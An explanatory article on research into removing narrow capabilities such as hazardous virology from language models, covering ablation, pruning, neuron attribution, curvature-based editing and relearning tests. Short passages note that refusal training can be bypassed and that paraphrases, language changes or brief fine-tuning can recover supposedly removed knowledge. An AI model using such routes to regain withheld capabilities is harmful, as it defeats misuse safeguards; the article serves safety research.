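# Removing narrow capabilities from a language model: entanglement, modularity and general reasoning

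## What does it mean to remove a capability and keep the rest?

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous body of writing to predict how a text continues. The same model can translate Portuguese, debug Python and answer exam questions in virology. Removing a capability means changing the model so that it can no longer do one of these things but can still do the others. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) informally defines a capability as the ability to perform a particular type of task. Researchers measure a capability by the model's scores on test questions, or by how well the model predicts text of the relevant kind.

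The usual reason for removing a capability is to prevent misuse. Much expert knowledge is dual-use. Roland and colleagues point out that the knowledge needed to manufacture vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed for biological weapons, and that cybersecurity skills serve attackers as well as defenders. A developer who cannot separate the harmful capabilities from the useful ones has to offer both to everyone or withhold both. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Developers may also want to remove knowledge that is harmless but unneeded. A coding assistant contains a great deal that no programmer will ever ask for, and Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025),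 in *On the creation of narrow AI*, suggest that narrower models could be smaller, and perhaps easier to understand and verify.

### The parts of a transformer

Almost all of today's language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is thousands long in a large model. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so what travels up the stack is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, express this in an equation. With a rescaling step left out, it amounts to

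h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + (Attn_2 + MLP_2) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the starting vector, h_ℓ is the stream after layer ℓ, and each bracket holds what one layer added.

The Attn term comes from the layer's attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. For each token, a head computes a set of weights over that token and the ones before it, then adds information from those positions in proportion to the weights. In "the vase fell off the shelf and it broke", a head can carry information about the vase to the position of "it". The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) term comes from the feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. Each number in the longer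 list is the output of one neuron.

Barez and colleagues describe a rough division of labour in which attention mostly routes and combines information, while feed-forward layers often transform it and retrieve facts. Many neurons respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human, a property called polysemanticity, which makes it hard for a developer to remove knowledge of virology by finding and deleting particular neurons. A concept may correspond better to a direction, meaning a particular combination of many numbers in the stream. Here, "component" means any piece of a model that a researcher can switch off, whether a neuron, a head, a whole layer, or a direction in the weights.

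Pre-training sets the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers in its matrices. The model reads passages of text and, at each point, outputs a probability for every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.5 gives about 0.7, and 0.01 gives about 4.6. The gradient shows how quickly, and in which direction, the loss would change if each weight increased slightly. The training program uses it to adjust every weight a little to lower the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. This procedure doesn't reward the model for keeping virology in one place. Fine-tuning uses the same procedure for a shorter time on a smaller, deliberately chosen body of text, starting from the pre-trained weights.

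To find out what a component contributes, researchers ablate it, meaning they replace its output with zero or with its average over other inputs, and then rerun the tests. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that switching off five attention heads in Meta's eight-billion-weight model Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on school mathematics problems by about 40 points and its general scores by about one point.

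Ablation results need careful interpretation because they depend on how the ablation is done. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value for the model, so a drop in score after zeroing a component may partly reflect later layers receiving unfamiliar input. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares two ways of coding the removal of an attention head on a single copying task. One acts after the layer has already mixed the outputs of all its heads, so it doesn't isolate any head. The measured effects of the two versions had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

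### Reasoning, in-context learning and memorised knowledge

General reasoning is the ability to draw correct inferences from the information at hand, across subjects. One test is to ask how Mira is related to Besk if Mira is Tolan's mother and Tolan is Besk's father. The names are invented, so a model can't answer by recalling facts about these people.

In-context learning is picking up a task or a fact from the prompt alone. Suppose a prompt pairs "sparrow" with "flim", "hammer" with "gost" and "trout" with "flim", then asks what goes with "saw". The answer is "gost", because animals get "flim" and tools get "gost", a rule that exists only in the prompt. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, stress that the weights stay fixed throughout, even when the pattern never appeared in training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3,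 gives an early demonstration in which the model had to use made-up words in sentences after seeing their definitions in the prompt. Given the invented verb "screeg", GPT-3 produced a sentence with "screeghed".

Memorised knowledge is facts or passages that training has stored in a model's weights and that the model can recall without being given them in the prompt. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use the example "In what year did the World Health Organization come into being?" because general knowledge of history cannot settle whether the answer is 1948 or 1949. A model that has not stored the correct year, 1948, has to guess.

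Most tasks don't separate knowledge from reasoning as cleanly as these examples do. Even the "flim" question requires knowing that a saw is a tool, and the question about Mira requires knowing what a grandmother is. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat knowledge retrieval and reasoning as ends of a continuum. They define retrieval as recalling information with little or no transformation, and reasoning as deriving something through intermediate steps such as inference, calculation or comparison.

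We also can't tell from a correct answer whether a model recalled it or worked it out. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a model that correctly states the value of 2 to the power of 100, which may have stored the 31 digits or calculated them. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, observe that one network has to do both. Storing every possible sum is wasteful when a rule for addition would do, but the capital of France has to be memorized because no rule yields it.

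A hard virology question may require a model to recall what a protein does and then work out the effect of a mutation. If the model fails after an intervention, we cannot tell from the score alone whether it lost the fact or the ability to infer. One remedy is to test reasoning on material where stored facts are useless. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat et al., 2025) takes linked facts from the public database Wikidata and generates two matching sets of documents, one with real names and one with invented names, so that Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent and Toronto becomes Metrovale. Both sets require the same inferences. The difference between a model's scores on the two sets measures how much it gains from stored facts about named people, places and things. General concepts, such as what a university is, stay available in both, which seems right for this purpose because a model without them could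 hardly reason about anything.

### Three strengths of removal

A removal experiment needs a forget set, which contains the data or tasks the model should lose, and a retain set, which contains those it should keep. In one of Deeb and Roger's experiments, the forget set consists of questions about the years in which major twentieth-century events happened, and the retain set is educational text from the web.

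Deciding how much knowledge to remove is often a matter of policy. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) ask in *Position* whether a model that must forget bomb-making should lose only step-by-step instructions or a good deal of chemistry as well. They would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for a stricter problem, in which the forget set is an exact subset of the training data and the resulting model must be nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without it. Removing "expert virology" is usually a looser goal, but the retrained model is still a useful reference. It will answer some questions about the forget set correctly by inference or luck, so the target accuracy after removal should not be zero.

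"Removed" can mean at least three things, in rising order of strength.

The weakest form of removal is refusal, where the model declines to use the capability. Developers achieve this by fine-tuning the model to refuse certain requests or by placing a filter around it. Roland and colleagues note that such measures leave the underlying capability intact, so a user who gets past the refusal has full access to it.

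Removal can also mean task failure, where the model attempts the questions and gets them wrong. Developers can produce this by training the model to give the right answers a low probability, or by disrupting its internal activity on the relevant topics. But a model can fail either because the information is gone or because the prompt no longer reaches it. Yoon and colleagues cite cases in which a paraphrase or a change of language was enough to recover supposedly forgotten material.

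The strongest standard for removal is that the model still fails after a relearning test. In this test, a researcher briefly fine-tunes the altered model on forget-set data and measures again, since a capability that was only hidden can return after very little training. Because the fine-tuning itself could teach the answers, Deeb and Roger split the forget set into two groups of unrelated facts, train on one group and test on the other. Learning the dates of some events doesn't help with the dates of others, so if accuracy on the untouched group rises, those dates must have been in the weights all along. They define a fact as fully removed if the weights after removal would be the same, apart from the randomness of training, had the fact been different, for example if the World Health Organization had begun in 1949 instead of 1948. Formally, I(U(θ), Y) = 0, where U(θ) is the weights after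 removal, Y is the true answer, and I is mutual information, the amount that can be learned about one quantity from the other.

The split works for isolated facts but much less well for skills, because practice on some exercises legitimately improves performance on others. For a skill, the sensible comparison is with a model that never had it and is given the same fine-tuning. The result also depends on how much fine-tuning the tester allows. Roland and colleagues use 512 sequences, about half a million tokens, and say that with a lot more data or computing power, even a model that never saw the material should partly acquire the capability. Removal can't stop someone from teaching a model virology again, but at most it can make this take as much data and computing power as teaching a model that never learned it.

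### An example with invented numbers

In a hypothetical example, a model is tested on questions with four options each, so blind guessing scores 25%. Before the intervention, the model scores 80% on the forget set and 70% on the retain set. Afterwards, it scores 30% and 67%.

The forget score fell from 55 points above chance to 5 points above it, so the intervention appears to have removed 91% of the skill, while the average retain score fell by three points. That looks like a good result, though the average could hide a large loss in one subject. If the retain set covers ten subjects equally, a three-point fall could mean that cell biology fell by thirty points and the other nine subjects didn't change.

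Now the researcher fine-tunes the model briefly on forget-set material, and the forget score rises to 70%, which is 45 points above chance, or 82% of the original skill. Suppose a model that never had the skill reaches 35% after the same fine-tuning. Then roughly 10 of those 45 points come from teaching, and most of the rest was still in the weights, so the intervention made the model fail the task but permanently removed very little of the skill.

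### Separability and modularity

Separability is the degree to which someone can remove one capability from a given model without harming others. It is a property of an existing model, and it varies with the pair of capabilities. For example, removing French without harming chemistry may be easier than removing virology without harming immunology. Two capabilities are entangled when they depend on the same components, so that removing one damages the other. Measured separability also depends on the removal method. If an imprecise intervention harms everything, a more precise one might still succeed, so poor results are weaker evidence against separability than good results are for it.

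In a modular model, the developer has designed the architecture or the training so that capabilities sit in parts that someone can remove, add or replace independently. Roland and colleagues try to do this with small detachable modules for subjects such as virology. An ordinary model might turn out to be quite separable though nobody planned it, and a model designed to be modular might still have learned its virology in the part that its modules share.

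How separable we should expect capabilities to be depends on what general ability is made of, and Michaud and colleagues describe two possibilities. A model may appear general because it has a large and diverse collection of task-specific circuits, in which case a developer should in principle be able to keep some and discard the rest. Or it may use a single unified algorithm for every task, in which case it could be difficult to make a narrow model as strong as a general one.

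## Do ordinary language models keep different abilities in different parts?

If a model's general ability is a collection of separate circuits, switching off the right components should break one ability and leave the others working. Researchers have tried this on many models not designed to be modular. They found that very different abilities, such as grammar and arithmetic, depend on largely different components, while closely related ones, such as Python and other programming languages, share many.

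### Pruning code out of a model

In an early experiment in 2023, a researcher tried to remove a model's ability to handle computer code while keeping its ability to handle other text, or the reverse. The experiment used Meta's OPT and Galactica models, ranging from 125 million to about 6.7 billion weights. The researcher measured how often the model's top guesses included the correct next token, separately on code and on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text.

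The experimenter used pruning, which permanently sets chosen neurons to zero. For every neuron in the feed-forward layers, the experimenter counted how often it was active on code and on general text, then deleted the neurons with the highest ratio of code activity to general-text activity. The experimenter then did another round of measuring and deleting, because other neurons sometimes take over the function of the deleted ones.

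The results form a curve. Put the model's remaining accuracy on code on the horizontal axis and its remaining accuracy on general text on the vertical axis, each as a share of the original. The intact model sits in the top right corner and a fully pruned one in the bottom left. If pruning damages both abilities equally, the model moves down the diagonal. If pruning removes only code, the model moves left along the top edge and drops only at the end, so the area under the curve is larger. Scale the area so that the diagonal gives 1, and it can range from 0 to 2. The score is then

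separability = 100 × |1 − area|

An area of 1.7 gives 70%. So does an area of 0.3, which means that general text went first and code survived.

Code and general text were about 65–75% separable in the larger models and about 45–65% in the smaller ones. Python was much harder to separate from other code, at only 20–35% in the larger models and 0–20% in the smaller ones. In the smallest, targeted pruning for Python did hardly better than deleting neurons at random. The Python comparison is more like removing virology from a model that should keep the rest of its biology.

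Each score covers the entire curve, including the part where the model can hardly predict anything, but a developer cares only about the beginning, where the model is still worth using. A score of 70% therefore doesn't mean that a developer could remove 70% of the model's coding ability without harming its other abilities. On the other hand, the scores may understate what is possible, because the general text included some code and the method of choosing neurons was crude.

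Pruning feed-forward neurons separated the two abilities better than pruning attention did, suggesting that feed-forward layers are more task-specific and attention is more general. The division isn't absolute. In *Dissecting Large Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots removed neurons according to how much they mattered for a target capability compared with overall performance, and found specialised neurons in both feed-forward and attention layers.

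### Language and three kinds of reasoning

Predicting the next token of a program draws on many abilities at once. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) used narrower tasks and much larger models. Their 46 tasks cover four domains, chosen because a distinct network in the human brain supports each one. Eight test language, such as whether a verb agrees with its subject. Twenty test formal reasoning, which covers arithmetic, logic and predicting what a short program will print. Nine test physical reasoning, such as whether a rubber duck floats, and nine test social reasoning, such as how someone feels after losing a competition. The six models have 24 to 123 billion weights and come from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families.

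To find the neurons that matter for a task, the researchers used a technique called attribution patching. It starts with two prompts that are almost identical but have different correct answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". They kept only pairs where the model solved both. They ran the model on each prompt and recorded the activation (the output) of every feed-forward neuron at the last token before the answer. They also calculated a gradient, which in this case is how much the model's preference for the first answer over the second would change if the neuron's activation rose slightly. Each neuron then gets a score:

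score = (activation on the original prompt − activation on the altered prompt) × gradient

The researchers add up these scores over all the pairs in a task.

For example, a grammar task might require the model to continue "The keys on the table" with "are" and "The key on the table" with "is". If a neuron's activation is 5 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and the gradient is 0.1, its score is (5 − 1) × 0.1 = 0.4. Another neuron with the same activations but a gradient of 0 scores 0, because it responds to the plural without affecting the verb. The score estimates the effect of replacing the neuron's activation with its value from the other prompt. Testing these replacements one neuron at a time would take over a million runs per prompt, whereas the gradient covers every neuron at once. The score is approximate because it assumes that the effect grows linearly with the activation.

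For each task, Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of neurons, between about 1,300 and 2,500 depending on the model, and compared the sets. They measured overlap as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. It averaged 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks in different domains. This means that two tasks from the same domain shared roughly 23% of their top neurons, and two from different domains about 6%. Two sets picked at random would share only about 0.1%, so even tasks from different domains shared far more neurons than expected by chance. Still, an algorithm that grouped the tasks by overlap alone came close to reproducing the four domains.

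To test whether these neurons affect the answers, they took the top neurons for one task, ran the model on a second task, and replaced those neurons' activations with the values from the second task's altered prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not. Language neurons were the most selective. Replacing their activations lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than half a point on tasks in the other domains. The result was weakest for social reasoning, where accuracy fell by 7.9 points within the domain and 2.0 points outside it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.074).

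Deleting these neurons would have an effect smaller than 25.9 points, because activations from the altered prompt also push the model towards a particular wrong answer. When the researchers instead set the neurons to zero in Qwen2.5-32B, scores on other tasks in the same domain fell by 8.5 points for language, 6.2 for formal reasoning, 3.7 for physical and 1.5 for social. A model that has lost its top neurons for one formal task can still do most other formal tasks.

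Cutting more widely does more damage, but the damage is less selective. In the same model, Han and colleagues repeated the replacement with smaller and larger sets of neurons:

| Neurons replaced | Loss on other tasks in the same domain (points) | Loss on tasks in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| Top 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| Top 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| Top 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

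The most specialised neurons are at the top of the ranking, and neurons that many tasks share are further down. Removing a capability thoroughly requires removing some of these shared neurons too.

The researchers also tested whether the overlap might reflect vocabulary rather than reasoning, since tasks in the same domain tend to use similar words. Grouping the tasks by wording recovered the four domains much less well than grouping them by neurons. They also ran all the experiments on GPT-2, an old model with 124 million weights. It solved 77% of the language pairs but at most 9% of the pairs in any reasoning domain. Guessing would give 25%, and GPT-2 scored lower mostly because it preferred the same answer for both prompts. Its neurons separated language from the three kinds of reasoning but did not clearly separate those three from one another. The researchers conclude that the division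 among kinds of reasoning appears only in models that can do the tasks.

The comparison with GPT-2 is probably weaker evidence than it looks. If a model treats both prompts alike, attribution patching detects little, however the model is organised internally. Seven of the nine physical tasks also share a prompt template, which might explain part of their overlap.

Even so, formal, social and physical reasoning used largely different neurons, so "general reasoning" may not be located in a single part of the model. A developer who wanted to preserve it would then need to protect several abilities, and a good logic score after the removal would be weak evidence that the model still understands people. But the analysis covered only feed-forward neurons at the last token of the prompt. A process common to all reasoning could still exist in the attention heads or at earlier tokens.

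### How small the critical parts for maths can be

In *Math Neurosurgery*, Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for individual weights that matter more for maths than for other tasks. They scored each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of the input it receives, added up over 500 maths problems, so a large weight that gets almost no input scores low. They then scored the weights in the same way on questions testing reading comprehension or general knowledge, and selected those that ranked near the top for maths but not for the other task.

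In a Llama model with one billion weights, this selection made up 1.5% to 1.8% of the weights. Setting them to zero destroyed nearly all of the model's performance on GSM8K, a standard set of school-level word problems. The model also did worse on maths tests that the researchers had not used to choose the weights. Its scores on reading and general knowledge fell about as much as they did when the researchers deleted the same number of weights at random.

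When Christ and colleagues deleted the top maths weights without first subtracting those that the other task needed, the model lost its other abilities too. So maths relies heavily on weights that other tasks also use, and the method works by sparing them. The maths-specific weights were spread about evenly through the layers, so there is no maths layer to remove. Making these weights slightly larger, by 10% in the smaller models and 1% in the largest, raised GSM8K scores by 4–17%. This is useful further evidence that the weights are involved in maths, because strengthening an irrelevant component should rarely improve a task, whereas deleting a component can break one for many reasons.

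Attention heads can be critical too. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* identifies the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B whose removal lowered the school maths score by about 40 points. Testing each of the model's 1,024 heads separately, and repeating the search for each of the five, would take 5,120 evaluations. The researchers instead switched off random groups of heads about 100 times and recorded the scores. They then used a regression that favours explanations involving few heads to work out which ones caused the drops. Across six Llama and Qwen models, removing the top five heads lowered the maths score by 23 to 60 points and the general score by at most 1.3. The team also found such heads for writing code, swearing and rhyming.

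Two attention heads account for most of the damage in Llama-3.1-8B, about 35 points together. Earlier work on the same model had examined both. In a sum, one attends mostly to the first number and the other to the second. They may therefore move the numbers to where the addition happens without doing any of the addition.

Some attention heads matter for nearly every ability. Switching off a single head in the second layer of the same model lowered its scores by 81 points on maths, 63 on code and 38 on the general tests, and made its answers repetitive or degenerate.

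Hazardous knowledge was harder to locate than maths. The researchers tested it with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on dangerous topics in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In the eight-billion-weight model, none of their methods lowered the WMDP score much, and the heads they found for the three subjects overlapped. In two smaller Llama models, switching off a single head reduced the score to the level of guessing. It also did this to the score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam with the same four-option format, while other general scores held up. The models seem to use this head to answer multiple-choice questions about any kind of knowledge. A developer who had checked only WMDP and those other tests might have concluded that the dangerous knowledge was gone.

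### Abilities spread across many layers

A capability need not own any neuron or head outright. It could occupy a few directions in the weights of many layers, alongside other capabilities that use other directions. Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, look for such directions by training a small correction to each of the model's main weight matrices:

W_new = W + (α/r) × B × A

The original matrix W stays fixed. Training adjusts two thin matrices, B and A, and the constant α sets the strength of the correction. The rank r is the number of independent directions the correction can use. In most experiments it is 2, a tiny fraction of the number in the full matrix. Training pushes the probabilities of the right and wrong answers on the target task together and penalises any effect the correction has on ordinary text.

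Fu and colleagues applied this to 24 abilities in turn in a Llama model with one billion weights. They measured the side effects partly by perplexity on ordinary text, which is another way of expressing the loss. Before any intervention, the model's perplexity was 11.1, which means it was about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely tokens.

| Ability removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Perplexity after |
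|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 82.5% | 57.5% | 11.1 |
| Logical reasoning | 93.9% | 51.5% | 11.3 |
| Reading comprehension | 62.1% | 24.1% | 17.2 |
| Memory and context | 75.0% | 41.7% | 18.0 |
| Language generation | 100% | 77.8% | 50.6 |

Removing translation had almost no effect on how well the model handled ordinary text, but removing language generation did harm it, presumably because the model needs the same machinery for everything it writes. Perplexity doesn't reflect every side effect. Removing common-sense reasoning raised perplexity only to 12.4, but it lowered the model's average score across the 24 abilities from 0.50 to 0.38, the largest general loss in the experiment.

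The translation test covers only single words, such as the French for "cat", and compares the probability of the correct word with that of one wrong word. The test sets contain only 20 to 40 questions each. Guessing between two answers gives 50%, so a fall to 57.5% leaves the model little better than guessing. Accuracy on mathematical computation, however, fell from 100% to 0%. A model that had forgotten its arithmetic should still be right about half the time, so a score of zero suggests that the model can still tell the right answer from the wrong one and has learned to give the wrong one a higher probability.

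In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) found much less specialisation. They had ChatGPT label the skills needed for questions from 174 multiple-choice datasets. They then pruned three models of the Llama 2 generation separately for each dataset, to see which parts of the model kept the most weights. They combined these results into a network linking skills to parts. Skills that relied on similar parts formed groups, but the groups did not match the usual categories of cognitive science, such as memory, language and social cognition.

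Bhandari and colleagues also tested the groups by fine-tuning. Training only the parts associated with the relevant skills changed those parts a lot, but gave no clear advantage in accuracy over training a random selection of the same size. Training the whole model worked best. They conclude that language models depend on distributed, interacting parts more than the human brain does.

This conflicts less with the results of Han and colleagues than it seems to. The parts in the network study are whole weight matrices, each containing millions of weights. The four domains in the 46-task study mostly share the same middle and late layers but use different neurons within them, so comparing only whole matrices would make those domains look mixed together. The fine-tuning experiment also measures where a model can improve at a skill, which may not be where the skill already is.

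Models' behaviour also provides an argument against a self-contained reasoning part. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, tested 24 models on writing, checking and repairing formal proofs, in a notation simple enough for a program to check every step. The models often wrote steps with logical errors, then rejected the same steps when shown them in isolation. If one reasoning module both wrote and checked the steps, we might expect it to reach the same verdict each time.

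That inference is shaky, because the same component could receive a cleaner input when a step stands alone than when it comes in the middle of a long proof. People also make mistakes that they would catch in someone else's work, but this doesn't show how many parts of their brains they use for logic. The finding is still a practical reason to test reasoning in more than one way after a removal, since a model that still checks proofs well may no longer write them well.

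### What a broken task says about where an ability is

Most of this evidence comes from disabling a component and finding that the model fails a task. This shows that the model, as it stands, needs the component for that task, but not that the ability is located there. For example, if the two heads in Llama-3.1-8B do deliver the numbers in a sum, a model without them can't work out 86 + 15, even though every weight that performs addition is still in place.

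*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* reports preliminary experiments that kept the heads critical for maths and switched off most of the others. The model did badly, so although it needs these heads for maths, they are not a maths module that could be taken out and used elsewhere.

A component can contribute to an ability even if removing it barely lowers the score. In the 2023 pruning experiments, other neurons took over from the deleted ones, and accuracy sometimes rose again after further pruning. So a small drop after one cut is poor evidence that the component wasn't involved in the task.

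The same flexibility could undo a removal. If a developer deletes the two heads that deliver the numbers but leaves the components that add them, a short round of fine-tuning might be enough for another head to start delivering the numbers. Christ and colleagues pruned their model more thoroughly, but their result doesn't rule out a similar recovery. The pruned model produced incoherent working when given a maths problem, which would happen whether it had lost the arithmetic itself or only the ability to set out the steps.

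## Can memorised knowledge be separated from reasoning in a trained model?

Removing virology from a model would be easier if the model kept its stored facts in one set of weights and its ability to draw inferences in another. The experiments on specialised neurons and attention heads compared subjects and skills, most of which combine facts and inference. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for the split directly in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They ranked parts of a model's weights by how widely the model uses them, then deleted the least widely used parts. The model lost most of its ability to recite memorised text but could still solve logic puzzles. Its factual knowledge and arithmetic suffered less than its recitation but more than its logical reasoning.

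Language models can recite long texts from memory. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* reports that Llama 3.1 70B can generate the whole first Harry Potter book almost word for word when prompted with only the opening chapter heading.

### What loss curvature measures

Training adjusts the weights until small further changes hardly lower the loss. At that point the slope of the loss is close to zero, so the effect of changing the weights depends mostly on the curvature, which is how quickly the slope itself changes. For a small step of size δ along some direction in the weights (a particular combination of changes to many of them),

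change in loss ≈ ½ × curvature × δ²

The more sharply the loss curves along a direction, the less the weights can move along it without doing damage.

Curvature depends on which text we use to measure the loss. If a model has memorised a passage word for word, a slight change to the weights behind it can stop the model from reciting it and sharply raise the loss on that passage. Earlier research therefore linked memorisation with high curvature. Merullo and colleagues argue that the link reverses when we average over many texts, because each memorised passage depends on its own directions in weight space.

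Suppose a model has memorised 1,000 passages. Each has its own direction, with a curvature of 100 for that passage and 0 for the other 999, so the average curvature along that direction is 100/1,000 = 0.1. Suppose the model also uses one direction for grammar in every passage, with a curvature of 2 each time. Its average is 2, twenty times higher. Ranking directions by average curvature therefore places those shared across many passages above those used to recall a single passage.

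### Ranking directions with K-FAC

A full description of the curvature needs a number for every pair of weights, which for a model with seven billion weights means about 49 quintillion numbers. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), a technique that researchers originally developed to speed up training, treats each weight matrix separately and replaces its share of this enormous table with two small ones:

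A = average of a aᵀ  G = average of g gᵀ  curvature ≈ G ⊗ A

Here a is the matrix's input vector, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one table by every entry of the other.

Each table has a set of perpendicular directions called eigenvectors, which together form a new coordinate system, or eigenbasis. An eigenvector vⱼ of A is a pattern in the inputs, and its eigenvalue μⱼ is the average squared strength of that pattern. An eigenvector uᵢ of G is a pattern in the outputs, and its eigenvalue λᵢ is the average squared sensitivity of the loss to it. Each pair of patterns defines one component of the weight matrix, which reads vⱼ from the input and writes uᵢ to the output. Its curvature mass is

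Πᵢⱼ = λᵢ μⱼ

So a component ranks high if its input pattern is common and the loss is sensitive to its output. Multiplying the two averages ignores any tendency for the underlying quantities to be high on the same tokens, which is one reason K-FAC is an approximation.

To edit a matrix W, Merullo and colleagues first calculate how much of each component it contains, Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀ W vⱼ. They then keep components in descending order of mass until these make up a chosen fraction ρ of the total, set the other coefficients to zero, and rebuild the matrix:

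W_new = sum of Cᵢⱼ uᵢ vⱼᵀ over the components kept

For example, take a tiny matrix with λ = (4, 1) and μ = (3, 1).

| Component | Curvature mass | Running share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| u₁, v₁ | 4 × 3 = 12 | 60% |
| u₁, v₂ | 4 × 1 = 4 | 80% |
| u₂, v₁ | 1 × 3 = 3 | 95% |
| u₂, v₂ | 1 × 1 = 1 | 100% |

With ρ = 0.75, the edit keeps the first two components, because the first alone reaches only 60%. The edit selects components by curvature, regardless of the size of their coefficients, so if the four coefficients were 2, 5, 7 and 3, it would keep the 2 and the 5 and delete the 7 and the 3.

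The main experiment used OLMo-2 7B, whose training data is public. The researchers collected the averages from about 20 million tokens of ordinary text. They set ρ to 0.60 and edited the matrices that feed into the neurons in layers 23, 24 and 25 of the model's 32 layers. The calculation needs no forget set, but the researchers used known memorised passages to choose the layers and ρ.

### From recitation to logic

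To measure recitation, Merullo and colleagues gave the model the first 64 tokens of passages it had memorised and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. It did so for 99.9% of passages before the curvature edit and 3.4% afterwards. On a separate set of historical quotations, recitation fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. They compared the edit with BalancedSubnet, which uses a list of memorised passages to learn which weights to switch off. BalancedSubnet lowered recitation of similar passages to 6.0%, but it was much worse than the curvature edit at removing the quotations, which were not on the list. The model could still recite 60% of them.

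The effects on other abilities formed a gradient:

| Kind of test | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Open-book questions, with the answer in a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Closed-book questions, answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Maths | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edit had a general cost too. Perplexity on ordinary text rose from 19.0 to 22.8.

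The clearest evidence that recall can be separated from reading comes from a trivia test given with and without the relevant Wikipedia page in the prompt. After the edit, the model's score fell from 78.0% to 64.8% without the page, but only from 76.0% to 72.0% with it. The edited model could still understand the questions and find the answers in the text, but it had lost some of the answers it used to give from memory.

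The edit harmed recall of rare facts most. The model could still name a country's largest city about as well as before, but its accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78%. Averaging curvature over ordinary text would produce this pattern, because a common fact appears often enough to raise the curvature of the directions that encode it. Results were similar for famous passages. The edited model still continued the preamble to the US Constitution correctly, but it put the Dursleys' Privet Drive house in London.

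This limits the edit as a way to remove virology. Expert knowledge is rare in ordinary text, so the edit will tend to delete it, but in every subject at once, because nothing in the ranking distinguishes virology from, for example, immunology. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam with up to ten options per question, the model's score fell from 47.8% to 45.3% in biology, from 34.5% to 30.1% in health and from 16.3% to 12.0% in chemistry, where it was not far above guessing before the edit.

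The memories may also be partly intact. After positional changes to the prompts, the average length of exact recitation doubled from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have fully removed anything, and they expect further training to bring some memories back.

### Why arithmetic suffered

In one test problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The model wrote the same working before and after the edit, with 80 sheep for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse. For the sum of 20, 80 and 160, the original model answered 260 and the edited one answered 220.

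Other scores show the same weakness. Accuracy fell from 67.5% to 44.7% on GSM8K, the set of school word problems, from 29.2% to 11.6% on arithmetic with several operations, and from 62.4% to 39.6% on counting objects. But accuracy at evaluating logical expressions such as "False or not True" rose from 76.4% to 81.2%. The maths score on MMLU-Pro dropped by a third, while the computer science score didn't change.

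Merullo and colleagues suggest that a model of this size may have memorised many sums, or may calculate them with precise machinery that few other texts require. Either would produce low average curvature, which shows only that the model rarely uses a direction on ordinary text. So arithmetic is closer to recall than to logic in how narrowly the model uses the weights behind it, but that doesn't mean arithmetic is a kind of recall. A larger model might calculate differently.

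Some of the logic results are weaker than they look. On a test of spotting invalid arguments, the model scored 54% before the edit and 52% after. It kept 96% of its score, but guessing gives 50%, so it had almost no skill to lose. A stronger result comes from a set of puzzles about who is lying, where guessing also gives 50% and the score went from 82.4% to 82.8%.

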